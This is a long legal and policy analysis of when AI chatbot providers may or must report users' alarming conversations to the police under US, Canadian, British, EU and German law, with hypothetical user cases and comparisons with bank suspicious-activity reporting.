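The most important exception is section 2702(b)(8) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code (2010). FindLaw has a more recent text with the same wording. It lets a provider disclose the contents of communications on these conditions:

| Wording | What it means for a referral |
|---|---|
| "to a governmental entity" | An American federal, state or local agency, which need not be the police |
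| "in good faith, believes" | The provider must honestly believe there is an emergency, but may be wrong |
| "an emergency" | The Act doesn't define this word |
| "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" | The person in danger can be the user, but a threat to property isn't enough |
| "requires disclosure without delay" | The authorities need the information now |
| "communications relating to the emergency" | The provider can hand over the relevant conversations, but not everything the user ever wrote |

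The exception's text doesn't require the danger to be imminent. An earlier version, according to the amendment notes on CounselStack, applied when a provider "reasonably believes" that there is an "immediate danger" of death or serious injury. Congress replaced that version in 2002, dropping "immediate" and requiring only good faith. OpenAI therefore applies a stricter test than the Act does when it limits its referrals to "imminent" risks.

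The exception's scope is less clear. Suppose a provider believes that User C, who claims to have bought materials, is six months from finishing a weapon. The provider could argue that "without delay" describes the disclosure, not the danger, and that the police need to know today because User C may move or close the account tomorrow. A lawyer for User C would reply that a danger six months away isn't an emergency in any ordinary sense. The wording supports either reading. The exception applies much more clearly to User D, who names a place to attack, as long as the reviewer believes the threat.

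The first condition is a problem for companies with users abroad because the Act defines a governmental entity as an American one. This exception therefore doesn't let a provider send a conversation directly to the police in Canada or Brazil, which may be why OpenAI reported the Brazilian farmer to the FBI. The rules for account records, such as a name or an email address, are looser, because the U.S. Code lets a provider give these to "any person other than a governmental entity". A provider could thus give a Canadian officer an account holder's name more easily than the chat that caused the alarm. Providers can also argue that users consented to disclosure when they accepted the privacy policy.

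A separate exception lets a provider give a law enforcement agency communications that were "inadvertently obtained" and "appear to pertain to the commission of a crime", even without an emergency. This might suit User C better, since possessing some materials without a peaceful purpose is already a federal crime. But the "inadvertently" requirement is hard to meet for a company that runs classifiers to find conversations about weapons, because it is deliberately looking for them. The company could say that it was only enforcing its own rules and came across a crime by accident.

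Neither exception fits User B, who keeps asking for production instructions and gives no purpose. Asking isn't a federal crime, and a reviewer who knows only that User B is persistent would struggle to honestly believe that someone's life is in danger. If the Act applies, reporting User B's conversations could be illegal.

The Act also requires the Attorney General to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department has received emergency disclosures from. That count excludes reports to local police, who received both of Anthropic's publicly known threat referrals.

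### Does the Act cover chatbots?

No reported court decision squarely answers whether the Stored Communications Act applies to AI chatbots, according to Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026). The Act covers services that let people send and receive electronic communications, and services that store or process data for the public. Congress had email and rented computer time in mind, and a person who types to ChatGPT is not writing to another person.

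*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that this makes no difference. When someone visits a website, their browser exchanges messages with a company's computer, and courts have readily treated those messages as electronic communications for more than 20 years. By the same reasoning, Pfefferkorn thinks the Act protects both the user's prompts and the model's replies. She also cites a federal search warrant for a ChatGPT account that relied on the Act, although she admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an older application.

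The strongest authority on the other side is a 2024 California Court of Appeal decision about social media. Adrian Pina, who was awaiting trial, charged with murdering his brother, wanted his brother's messages from Meta and Snap. The court decided that the Stored Communications Act did not stop the companies from handing over the messages, because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. The same reasoning could easily apply to AI companies, since they read some conversations to enforce their rules and many use conversations to train models.

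Pell and Salgado (2024) argued in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the decision upset a decades-old understanding of the Act. EFF, a digital rights group, has asked the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025), lists the appeal as pending, but its latest entry is from February 2025.

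The Act also allows a provider to disclose a message with the consent of its intended recipient. An email provider such as Google only carries its users' emails to other people, but an AI company such as OpenAI could argue that it is the intended recipient of whatever people type to its model. If a court agreed, OpenAI could consent to its own disclosures, and the Act would hardly restrain it.

If the Act doesn't apply, a provider may report anyone, including User B, as long as its own promises and state privacy law allow it. For now, companies mostly act as if the Act applies. Van Dort points out that OpenAI's policy on government requests closely follows the emergency exception, and Pfefferkorn notes that outside emergencies the company requires a warrant before giving American police the content of a chat. She finds the policy of xAI, which develops Grok, more ambiguous because it also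 mentions subpoenas, which are easier to get than warrants.

### The duty to report child sexual abuse material

Federal law imposes one reporting duty on online providers. Under section 2258A of Title 18, a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of facts showing an apparent child sexual exploitation offence must report it "as soon as reasonably possible". The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that forwards it to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first violation and more for later ones.

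The section says providers need not monitor users or search for such material. A company that does neither will rarely have actual knowledge of it, and so will rarely have to report anything.

It also treats past and future crimes differently. A provider *must* report an apparent violation, but *may* report facts that only suggest a violation involving abuse images "may be planned or imminent". Congress thus left predictions to the provider's judgement even in its strictest reporting law, and a duty to report people who might build a weapon would depend almost entirely on predictions.

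### Misprision of felony

Section 4 of Title 18 punishes misprision of felony with up to three years in prison. It doesn't create a general duty to report crime, because it applies only to someone who knows that a federal felony has been committed, "conceals" it and doesn't tell the authorities as soon as possible.

Silence alone doesn't break this law. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court noted that courts had read it to require both knowledge of the crime and some act of concealment. A provider that reads an alarming chat, bans the user and does nothing else has concealed nothing, but deleting the chat to keep it from investigators would be an act of concealment.

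The felony must also have happened already, which excludes most of what worries AI providers. User C might be committing a felony by possessing the materials, and the two people behind User F might already have committed conspiracy. But the provider has only User C's word about the materials and may not know that User F is two people, so it would be hard to prove that anyone at the company knew of a felony.

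### The 2015 terrorism bill

In June 2015 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence voted 15 to 0 for an intelligence bill that would have created a much wider duty. Section 603 applied to companies offering communication or computing services to the public. The committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2016* (2015) explains that these companies would have had to report when they knew that someone was using their technology for a "potential terrorist attack", and compares this duty with the child-abuse law. The bill itself used the term "terrorist activity" but didn't define it.

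Three senators on the committee, Ron Wyden, Martin Heinrich and Mazie Hirono, voted for the bill but wanted to hear from the companies about section 603. They expected it to change little because it required no monitoring, but the companies disagreed. Wyden (2015), in *Intelligence Authorization Bill for Fiscal Year 2016*, told the Senate that an industry group had predicted "an impossible compliance problem" and a flood of reports about harmless material. He added that the FBI's director had said the companies were "pretty good about telling us" about serious concerns, and that no law enforcement or intelligence agency had yet said the provision would help catch terrorists. He blocked an attempt to pass the bill without debate.

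A week later, 31 civil liberties groups and trade associations sent the Senate a letter, which Human Rights Watch (2015) published. They argued that a provider can't reliably tell a threat from a religious belief or a joke between friends, and would report all three to stay within the law. The bill set no limits on what the government could do with a report, and the people reported would never know they had been reported. The groups also pointed out that the Stored Communications Act already allowed voluntary reports.

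The Senate removed the provision on 21 September, according to The Intercept (2015). Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr brought it back in December as a separate bill. Feinstein said in its defence that companies would not have to look for terrorist activity, only report it "when they come across it" (quoted in Geier, *These Senators Want Facebook and Twitter to Snitch on ISIS*, 2015). The bill did not advance after it was introduced (ProPublica, *S.2372*, 2015).

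The opponents had their own reasons to dislike the duty, and nobody can check their prediction because the duty never became law. But the incentive they described was real. A company that missed a terrorist would have broken the law, while one that reported a thousand innocent people would have faced few consequences. Feinstein's answer addressed a different complaint. Requiring actual knowledge doesn't fix a vague definition, because a company can know exactly what a user wrote and still not know whether it counts as "terrorist activity".

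One part of the December bill was more precise. Inside Privacy's *Senators Introduce Online Terrorist Activity Reporting Bill* says it expressly covered the distribution of information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction, and referred to the existing criminal ban on distributing it. That ban, section 842(p), doesn't cover people who only ask for instructions, so this part of the bill would not have covered User B or User C.

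The idea of a legal duty to report has returned with AI. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, told the *New York Times*, in an article that The Star reprinted, that chatbot companies should have to file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do. Yahoo's Sean Zadig replied that a legal duty might make things worse by turning companies into agents of the government, whose investigations could then count as unconstitutional searches.

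### Bills on chatbots in 2026

State legislators have written many bills about chatbots, but few about reporting to the police. In March 2026, Gluck and Fryc (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states and three federal proposals in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. Their table of the 18 state bills that had advanced furthest includes a code for emergency reports to law enforcement, but none of the 18 is marked with it. Later bills may differ.

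California's AB 1988, the PAUSE Act, came closest to addressing the problem. It would apply when a user makes a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm themselves or others. After the first such statement, the chatbot would have to warn the user and recommend human support. After a second within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until an employee or agent of the company had reviewed the chat. The company would also have to monitor conversations for these statements, whereas the child-abuse law does not require monitoring.

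The bill would not require the reviewer to call anyone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026) explains that each company would publish its own policy, which could include notifying the authorities, and that the bill doesn't "dictate any particular outcome". From 2028 the company would send annual data, without users' names, to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. User D would trigger the pause by repeating the threat. User B and User C wouldn't, because neither has said they want to hurt anyone.

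The bill passed the Assembly but stalled in the Senate. The last action listed in GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) is a committee hearing on 26 June, which the bill's author cancelled. The two-year session has since ended, so the bill is dead unless the Senate revived it later in the summer.

In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a gunman's use of ChatGPT before the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to The Answer Tampa's *Uthmeier launches criminal probe into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies on users who threaten others and on reporting crimes to the police. In September, Uthmeier proposed criminal penalties for companies whose AI products are involved in a crime, including fines, payments to victims and suspension from doing business in the state.

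He had not released a text by then, and FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* found it unclear how prosecutors would decide that a chatbot had "participated" in a crime. WUWF (2026) reports that legislators can't consider the proposal before March 2027 unless someone calls a special session. Press accounts mention no duty to report users. A law of this kind would mainly give companies a reason to make their models refuse, since reporting a user afterward would not undo the model's help.

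### Reports about incidents

California requires some AI companies to report to the state about their models rather than their users. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom has signed (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), requires developers of the most advanced models to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours.

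The law's definition of an incident covers events such as people being hurt because a developer lost control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But that harm must already have happened, so gathering materials doesn't count as an incident, however much the model has helped the user.

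### A request from prosecutors

In late 2026, 21 state and local prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about gun violence. They asked the companies to have people review high-risk conversations involving firearms, and to refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. They also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026).

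The letters are requests with no legal force. The emergency exception already allows companies to do most of what the prosecutors want, but it covers disclosing messages only to governmental entities. A provider could use it to send a suicidal user's messages to a county's crisis team, but would need the user's consent or another exception to send them to a team run by a private charity.

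## How do reporting duties differ in Canada, Britain and the European Union?

American law leaves most referrals to the provider's judgement. Canadian law does too for now, though a bill before Parliament would make providers publish how they decide. In Britain, it is a crime to withhold certain information about terrorism from the police, and the European Union has a reporting duty that may or may not cover chatbots. The large providers have users in all these places, so several laws can apply to one alarming chat.

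### Canada's privacy law

Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000) lets a company disclose personal information without consent only in listed circumstances. The emergency exception in section 7 is wider than the American one in one respect. A company may give the information to any person who needs it because of an emergency that threatens someone's "life, health or security". A provider could therefore call a school, a relative or a crisis line run by a private charity.

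The company must then tell the user about the disclosure in writing "without delay", if the user is alive. That does little harm when the user is suicidal. But if User C has a shed full of chemicals, a letter saying that the police know about them would give User C time to move them, or a reason to attack sooner.

Another exception, which has no notice requirement, lets a company give information to a "government institution" on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of Canadian, provincial or foreign law that has happened, is happening or is about to happen. This fits User C's case, because having a chemical weapon or an unlicensed pathogen is already a crime in Canada. The reviewer would still want more evidence than User C's word.

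User B's questions probably aren't a crime in Canada, but the same exception also applies when the company merely "suspects" that the information relates to national security. A reviewer who sees someone ask for nerve-agent instructions twenty times could honestly suspect that, so Canadian law may permit a report about User B that American law might forbid.

Section 7 permits these disclosures but does not require a provider to report a planned attack. In June 2026 the government introduced another bill, C-36, which would replace the part of PIPEDA that contains these exceptions, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026).

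### Bill C-34

In March 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the Canadian government planned to ask its online-safety advisers whether chatbot companies should have to report imminent threats of violence. Patriquin and Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa mulls workaround to pass online harms bill without tackling AI* that the government was also thinking of leaving chatbots out of the online harms bill so that it would pass faster. The privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for "appropriate thresholds" in any new rules (Global News).

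The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), which ministers introduced on 10 June, covers chatbots but contains no duty to report users to the police. It would create a Digital Safety Act and a Digital Safety Commission to enforce it. The Act would apply to chatbots that hold human-like conversations and could simulate a lasting relationship, such as a friendship, if they have enough users or cabinet designates them as risky. ChatGPT and Claude would very likely qualify. A specialised program for designing proteins probably wouldn't, even though it might be more useful to someone making a biological weapon.

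Section 51 requires a chatbot to interrupt the conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure a person, and to direct the user to a crisis service with a human available at that moment. The same applies to suicide and self-harm. As with California's stalled AB 1988, User D would trigger this requirement, but Users B and C wouldn't.

Unlike the California bill, section 51 doesn't require anyone at the company to read the chat. The referral to a helpline could help a lonely, angry teenager, but a determined attacker can ignore it and will have learned which sentences to avoid.

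Section 58 would require each operator to file a "digital safety plan" with the Commission and publish a version of it. Under paragraph (f), the plan must describe the criteria and processes, "if any", that the operator uses to decide whether to notify the police about content suggesting that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. Under paragraph (g), it must give the number of notifications, the name of each police force notified and the circumstances of each notification.

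Because of the words "if any", a company with no criteria could comply by saying that it has none, and a company that never calls the police could comply by leaving out paragraph (g). The bill therefore requires an operator to disclose any reporting threshold it has, but not to have one or to report anybody.

The published version would contain less than the Commission sees. It must omit the circumstances of each notification and anything else about notifications that could harm a criminal investigation. Operators may also leave out confidential technical information, and some will surely argue that this covers their detection methods. Canadians would still normally learn which agencies OpenAI had contacted, information the company didn't disclose when it announced its 200 referrals. They wouldn't learn how many of the people reported turned out to be harmless, because the bill doesn't require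 operators to report outcomes.

Section 17 comes closest to setting a threshold. It orders the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), what to send and how to send it. They would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. Reasonable suspicion is already a low standard, and here the operator need only suspect a risk. The standard doesn't mention imminence, so it could cover User C even if the weapon were a year away.

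The Commission could choose a narrower set of circumstances within that standard. It must first consult the RCMP and the privacy commissioner, and must tell the commissioner why if it rejects their advice. Breaching the Act can cost an operator $10 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but ignoring a guideline isn't a listed violation.

Section 52 is the one part of the bill that might create a reporting duty without further legislation. It obliges operators to take whatever measures the regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill. Read literally, those measures could include calling the police. That reading is hard to reconcile with section 128, which requires the minister to review the Act within three years of its coming into force and recommend whether operators should have to notify the police. The recommendation would have much less point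 if the power already existed. On that timetable, Parliament might not receive it until 2030 or later.

The bill also has two gaps that would affect an investigation. Under section 12, operators do not have to search for harmful content, so a provider that doesn't read users' chats would have nothing to report. Social media companies must keep violent content for a year after blocking it, but chatbot operators have no similar duty to keep a banned user's chats.

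### Where the bill stands

The second-reading debate on the Safe Social Media Act had not yet begun on 23 October, when *'Waiting too long'* (Griffin, 2026) reported on young people's calls for a stronger bill. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that by 5 December the Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to turn to amendments in the new year. Marc Miller, the minister responsible, told the committee he was open to amendments, and because his party has a majority, he can decide which of them pass.

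The best-known proposals concern social media. The Conservatives want a narrower definition of hate content. Emily Laidlaw of the University of Calgary wants to delay the ban on accounts for under-16s until the Commission can assess companies' safety plans. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) recommends removing the ban. He also counts 50 important decisions that the bill postpones, including 31 left to a Commission that doesn't exist yet.

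Section 17 offers national advice, not the national minimum threshold that British Columbia's premier had asked for. Changing "should" to "must" would bring the guidelines close to the minimum he wanted, but Parliament would then have to decide how certain a reviewer has to be, which the bill currently leaves to the Commission. A duty would also strengthen the objection under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, since the Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists protection from unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects.

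### Britain's crime of staying silent

Britain already has a duty of the kind Canada has put off, though only for terrorism. Parliament added section 38B to the Terrorism Act 2000 after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It requires people to tell the police, as soon as reasonably practicable, about information they know or believe "might be of material assistance" in preventing another person's act of terrorism, or in securing someone's arrest or conviction in the United Kingdom for committing or preparing one. The maximum sentence for failing to report is ten years, but defendants have a defence if they prove they had a reasonable excuse.

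Prosecutors have mostly used the section against attackers' relatives and friends. In 2008 a jury convicted Yeshi Girma of failing to disclose what she knew. Her husband had tried to blow up a London Underground train on 21 July 2005.

Nothing in section 38B exempts a provider's reviewers. Suppose a reviewer in London reads a chat in which a user plans to poison a crowd for a religious cause, and she believes the plan is real. Section 38B requires her to tell the police. Her manager may decide that the case doesn't meet the company's threshold, but that doesn't obviously release her from that duty. The Act's separate duty to report terrorist finance has an express defence for employees who follow their employer's reporting procedure, but section 38B does not. She would have to argue that relying on the procedure was a reasonable excuse. A jury might well accept that, but it would be safer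 for her to call the police.

The company could also be liable, because "person" in British statutes normally includes companies. But prosecutors would have to show that someone senior enough in the company shared her belief.

The duty has three important limits, the first of which is motive. User D has not mentioned a cause, so the planned attack, like the Southport murders, may not count as terrorism in British law. A cautious reviewer might report User D anyway, since the section requires only a belief that the information *might* help.

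Section 38B also depends on what a person actually believes, so it doesn't apply to a reviewer who should have been worried but wasn't, or to a chat that nobody has read. In December 2012 Michael Adebowale told an extremist abroad, in an online exchange, that he wanted to kill a soldier. Five months later he and another man murdered the soldier Lee Rigby in a London street. The company that hosted the exchange, which the press identified as Facebook, had automatically closed several of Adebowale's accounts over links to terrorism, but nobody there had reviewed them or contacted the authorities. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee concluded in 2014 that MI5 might well have prevented the murder if it had seen the exchange. Section 38B couldn't have applied, because nobody at the company knew what Adebowale had written.

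It is unclear how far the section applies abroad. It lets prosecutors bring a case in any place where the person has been since learning the information. A reviewer in California who later flew to London might be at risk of prosecution, but a court could easily decide that Parliament didn't intend to require people in California to report to British police.

British law permits companies to report planned attacks that aren't meant to advance a cause, but doesn't require them to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made preventing crime and responding to emergencies "recognised legitimate interests", so a company that needs to share personal data for either purpose doesn't first have to weigh the user's interests against its own. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires reports of child sexual exploitation but not of planned violence.

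### Article 18 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union's duty is broader, if it applies. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act covers any provider of a "hosting service" that becomes aware of information "giving rise to a suspicion" of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime may have happened, be happening or be "likely to take place". The provider must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. Providers that breach the Act can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

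Article 18 does not require a political motive, a named victim or imminent danger. User C would probably meet the test once a reviewer took the claim about materials seriously. OpenAI's threshold of "an imminent and credible risk" would then be too high for the EU, and the company would break the law whenever it banned such a user without reporting them. User B is a harder case. Persistence may arouse suspicion, but the reviewer would have to suspect a particular kind of crime and think it likely, and questions alone give little basis for that.

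The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user provides, at the user's request. A social network clearly does this, but a chatbot does it only in part.

The argument for including chatbots starts from the prompts, which the user writes and the provider keeps in an account history that the user can reopen, search and delete. Users also upload files, and some publish custom chatbots for other people to use. Article 18 refers to "any information" that the provider becomes aware of, so it wouldn't matter that the model wrote the replies.

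The argument against treating ChatGPT as a hosting service is that people use it to get answers, and storing their conversations is incidental. The model's replies also come from the provider's own system, while the hosting rules were written for companies that store other people's material. On this view, saving conversations doesn't make a chatbot a hosting service, just as saving customers' messages on its website doesn't make a bank one.

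The first argument seems somewhat stronger for saved chats, because the definition doesn't require storage to be the main purpose of the service. Oddly, though, it would mean that someone planning a poisoning could take a conversation outside Article 18 by choosing a temporary chat, which the history doesn't keep. The provider may still hold a copy for safety checks, but no longer at the user's request. Treating ChatGPT's web search as a search engine under the Act wouldn't bring the conversation under Article 18 either, because that article doesn't apply to search engines.

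Even where Article 18 applies, it doesn't require a provider to search for evidence of crimes. The Act bans general monitoring obligations and, according to its preamble, gives no legal basis for profiling users to find possible criminals.

### Is a voluntary report lawful in Europe?

If Article 18 doesn't cover chatbots, a provider needs another legal ground for sending a European user's chat to the police. Three grounds in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) might apply.

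| Ground | When it would support a referral | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Legal obligation | A European or national law requires the report | Depends on whether Article 18 or a national duty applies |
| Vital interests | Someone's life is in danger | Suits a specific emergency, not routine scanning |
| Legitimate interests | The provider's reasons outweigh the user's | The EU's highest court has doubted that a private company can use it to help fight crime |

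The doubt about legitimate interests comes from a 2023 Court of Justice judgment in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Meta had listed sharing information with law enforcement among its reasons for combining users' data. The court held that a private company can't in principle treat such sharing as its own legitimate interest, because it is unrelated to the company's business. The company could rely on that reason if a law obliged it to share the data.

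But the GDPR's preamble says that a company pursues a legitimate interest when it tells the authorities about possible crimes or threats to public security "in individual cases". This can be reconciled with the court's ruling, since the court was considering the mass combination of data about everybody and the preamble concerns single reports. A referral about User D therefore looks reasonably safe. Scanning every chat to find User D is harder to defend on this ground, though a provider can also say that it scans to enforce its own rules.

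Chats about weapons may also reveal a user's religion, politics or mental illness, which the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. So a provider may be in a safer legal position if it is required to report than if it can choose, because the requirement would supply the legal ground that the court accepted.

### Germany

Germany has an older duty that falls on individuals. Section 138 of its Criminal Code punishes anyone who credibly learns that someone is planning a listed serious crime, while the crime can still be prevented, and doesn't report it in time. The listed crimes include murder, causing an explosion and poisoning that endangers the public. The maximum sentence is five years, or one year if the failure to report was grossly careless. A person can meet the duty by telling the authorities or warning the intended victim.

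Section 138 doesn't require a political motive, so it would cover User D if the plan were real and the reviewer had good reason to believe it. It is less clear that the section covers User C, because a reviewer who learns that someone bought chemicals for an unknown purpose hasn't yet learned of a plan to murder anyone, though the purchase may itself be a crime. The section binds the reviewer in Berlin, not her employer, because German criminal law applies to people, not companies.

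In 2021 Germany also tried to put a duty on companies, through an amendment to its Network Enforcement Act that took effect in February 2022. Large social networks had to report certain illegal posts, including death threats, incitement to hatred and preparation of a serious act of violence, to the Federal Criminal Police Office, along with the user's IP address. The duty applied after someone had complained about a post and the network had removed it, so companies were mostly reporting words already published rather than predicting what someone would do. The police expected about 250,000 reports a year, roughly three hundred times OpenAI's recent rate of referrals.

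Few of those reports arrived. Google and Meta went to court, and in March 2022 a court in Cologne ruled that Germany couldn't enforce the duty against their Irish subsidiaries. Under European law, an online company is generally regulated by the country where it is based. In 2024, the Digital Services Act took over and Germany repealed most of its own Act. The same federal police office now receives reports under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act.

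The ruling matters for chatbots because OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European users through Irish companies. If Germany passed its own law requiring chatbot providers to report users like User C, both companies could raise the same objection. An effective reporting duty would probably have to come from EU or Irish law.

### A user in Hamburg and a provider in California

Suppose User C lives in Hamburg and tells an American company's chatbot that they have bought materials for a chemical weapon. The company has an Irish subsidiary, and the reviewer who reads the chat works in London. User C has not mentioned a cause, a victim or a date.

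| Law | Effect on this chat | Who would receive a report |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | May forbid disclosure if there is no emergency | American agencies only, under the emergency exception |
| Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Requires a report if the chatbot is a hosting service | Germany's federal police |
| Britain's section 38B | Binds the reviewer if she believes User C may be a terrorist | A British constable |
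| Germany's section 138 | Probably doesn't reach a reviewer in London | German authorities or the intended victim |

No single law governs the case, and the laws in the first two rows may conflict. Article 18 could oblige the company to send German police all relevant information, while the American Act could forbid it to send them the conversation. Both results depend on unsettled questions, and the company could argue that its Irish subsidiary holds the data and makes the report. But if it wrongly sends or withholds the conversation, it breaks either American or European law.

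As a practical compromise, the company could split the report. Because the American Act is looser about account records, the company could send User C's name and internet address to the German police with a short warning, and send the chat to the FBI if it believes there is an emergency. The FBI could then pass the chat to the German police, as it did in the case of the Brazilian farmer. This would be slower, and the German officers would start with a name and very little explanation of why they should visit User C.

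If User C hides their location, the company may not know which country is concerned. Article 18 then requires it to inform Europol (the EU's police agency), the police where the company is established (which would be Ireland), or both. If User C turns out to live in Toronto, Article 18 would not obviously apply unless the victims were in Europe, and the company would again have to decide under PIPEDA whether to report.

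If User C lived in a country whose police torture prisoners and call peaceful opponents terrorists, none of the duties above would oblige an American provider to contact those police. But the police may be the only people who can reach User C before the weapon is ready, and the people User C might poison have the same claim to protection as people in Hamburg.

The American rules give some unintended protection here, because American agencies would receive the conversation first and could decide what to pass on. But account records don't go through this screening, and a dissident's name and address may be the most dangerous information to disclose. In 2004 Yahoo's Hong Kong business gave Chinese authorities account information that helped them identify Shi Tao, a journalist who had emailed a foreign website about the government's instructions to the press. He was sentenced to ten years in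 prison. Yahoo was answering an official demand, but a company can cause the same harm by volunteering a name.

Governments usually extradite a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, and may refuse when the offence is political. A provider could follow a similar rule by reporting abroad only what would also be a serious crime at home, going through its own government, and leaving out the user's politics. This rule suits mass-casualty weapons better than most subjects, because nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges members to make chemical weapons a crime, whereas states disagree widely about who is a terrorist. The rule wouldn't protect User C from torture after an arrest, so a provider would still need a much stronger case to send a name to that government than to Germany's.

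## What do existing reporting duties teach about setting the trigger?

Banks already file the kind of suspicious-activity reports that Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, wants from chatbot companies. Online platforms report child sexual abuse material, European shops report odd purchases of chemicals that can be used in bombs, and synthetic DNA companies check who is ordering dangerous sequences. Each industry has its own trigger, the set of facts that leads a company to report someone.

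| | Bank reports (US) | Child abuse reports (US) | Explosives ingredients (EU) | Synthetic DNA (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | Reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use the chemical to make explosives | A dangerous sequence and a customer the company can't verify |
| Deadline | 30 days, or 60 if the bank can't name a suspect | As soon as reasonably possible | 24 hours | None fixed |
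| Recipient | A Treasury bureau | A national non-profit | A national contact point | The FBI |
| Protection for the reporter | Immunity from customers' lawsuits | Immunity, except for misconduct such as malice | No immunity in the EU law, but countries should protect the reporter's identity | None specific to these reports |
| Penalty for silence | Fines, and prison for wilful breaches | Fines | Each country sets its own | None in law |
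| Reports a year | 4.8 million | 21.3 million | No published EU total | No published total |
| Share that prove useful | Disputed; a bank lobby says 4% get any follow-up | An estimated 5% to 8% lead to an arrest | Unknown | Unknown |

### Millions of reports about money

An American bank has to file a suspicious activity report when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction involves the proceeds of crime, is meant to evade the reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The usual minimum is $5,000, according to GAO, Congress's auditor. "Has reason to suspect" is a stricter standard than Britain's section 38B, which depends on what a person actually believes, because a bank can break the law by failing to suspect something it should have suspected. Under the same wording, an AI company would have to worry about every alarming chat that its classifiers had scored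 too low.

FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports, received 4.8 million in the year to September 2025, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). People disagree about how many of them help. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, found that banks in its study filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017 and that about 4% led to any follow-up from law enforcement. The institute wants less paperwork, and its figure probably leaves out reports that officers read without contacting the bank.

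Investigators are much more positive about bank filings. American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says* describes a GAO survey in which 59% of personnel at six federal agencies said they had used the filings to start or assist new investigations. In FinCEN's own survey, 91% of respondents found the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the survey less useful.

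Both sides can be right, because investigators mostly use the reports to look up people they already suspect. In 88.6% of the criminal investigations that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened that year, the main subject appeared in some kind of bank filing, but only 11.7% of the investigations began with a filing. If the police have never heard of User C, who claims to have bought materials, an AI provider's referral has the harder task of giving them enough reason to start an investigation.

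Very few bank reports involve terrorism. By FinCEN's figures, 636 of the year's reports, or roughly one in 7,500, were linked to subjects of the FBI's international terrorism programme.

In the Netherlands, companies report "unusual" transactions to a financial intelligence unit, whose analysts pass on to the police only those they find suspicious. The unit received more than 3 million reports in 2025 and passed on 92,043 transactions, or about 3%, according to FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026). About half of the transactions passed on concerned people whom investigators already suspected.

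In the Dutch system, some reports are automatic, for example when a credit card payment exceeds €15,000, while others depend on the company's own suspicion. Automatic triggers produced 60% of the reports in 2025, but only about 13% of the transactions that analysts passed on to investigators. A report based on suspicion was therefore roughly ten times as likely to reach an investigator, though this is an estimate because some of those transactions may come from earlier years' reports. American experience with automatic reports is similar. Banks must generally report cash deposits above $10,000, and GAO found that law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open only about 5.4% of the cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

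An AI provider that reported every chat mentioning a particular poison would be using an automatic trigger. The rule would be easy to apply, but it would make the report on User C hard to find among thousands of reports on students like User A.

### Why banks report too much

A cautious bank files a report whenever it is in doubt, because the penalties for poor monitoring can be large and there is no comparable penalty for reporting an innocent customer. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had failed to monitor huge numbers of transactions. The law protects a bank from being sued over a report and forbids it to tell the customer, who therefore can't complain.

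Bankers call this defensive filing. Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity* attributes it mainly to fear of criticism from bank examiners, and quotes an IRS agent named Horton: "If everything is important, then nothing is important." Opponents of the 2015 terrorism bill predicted that online companies would react the same way to a reporting duty. The best available evidence on that prediction comes from banks, and it mostly supports the prediction.

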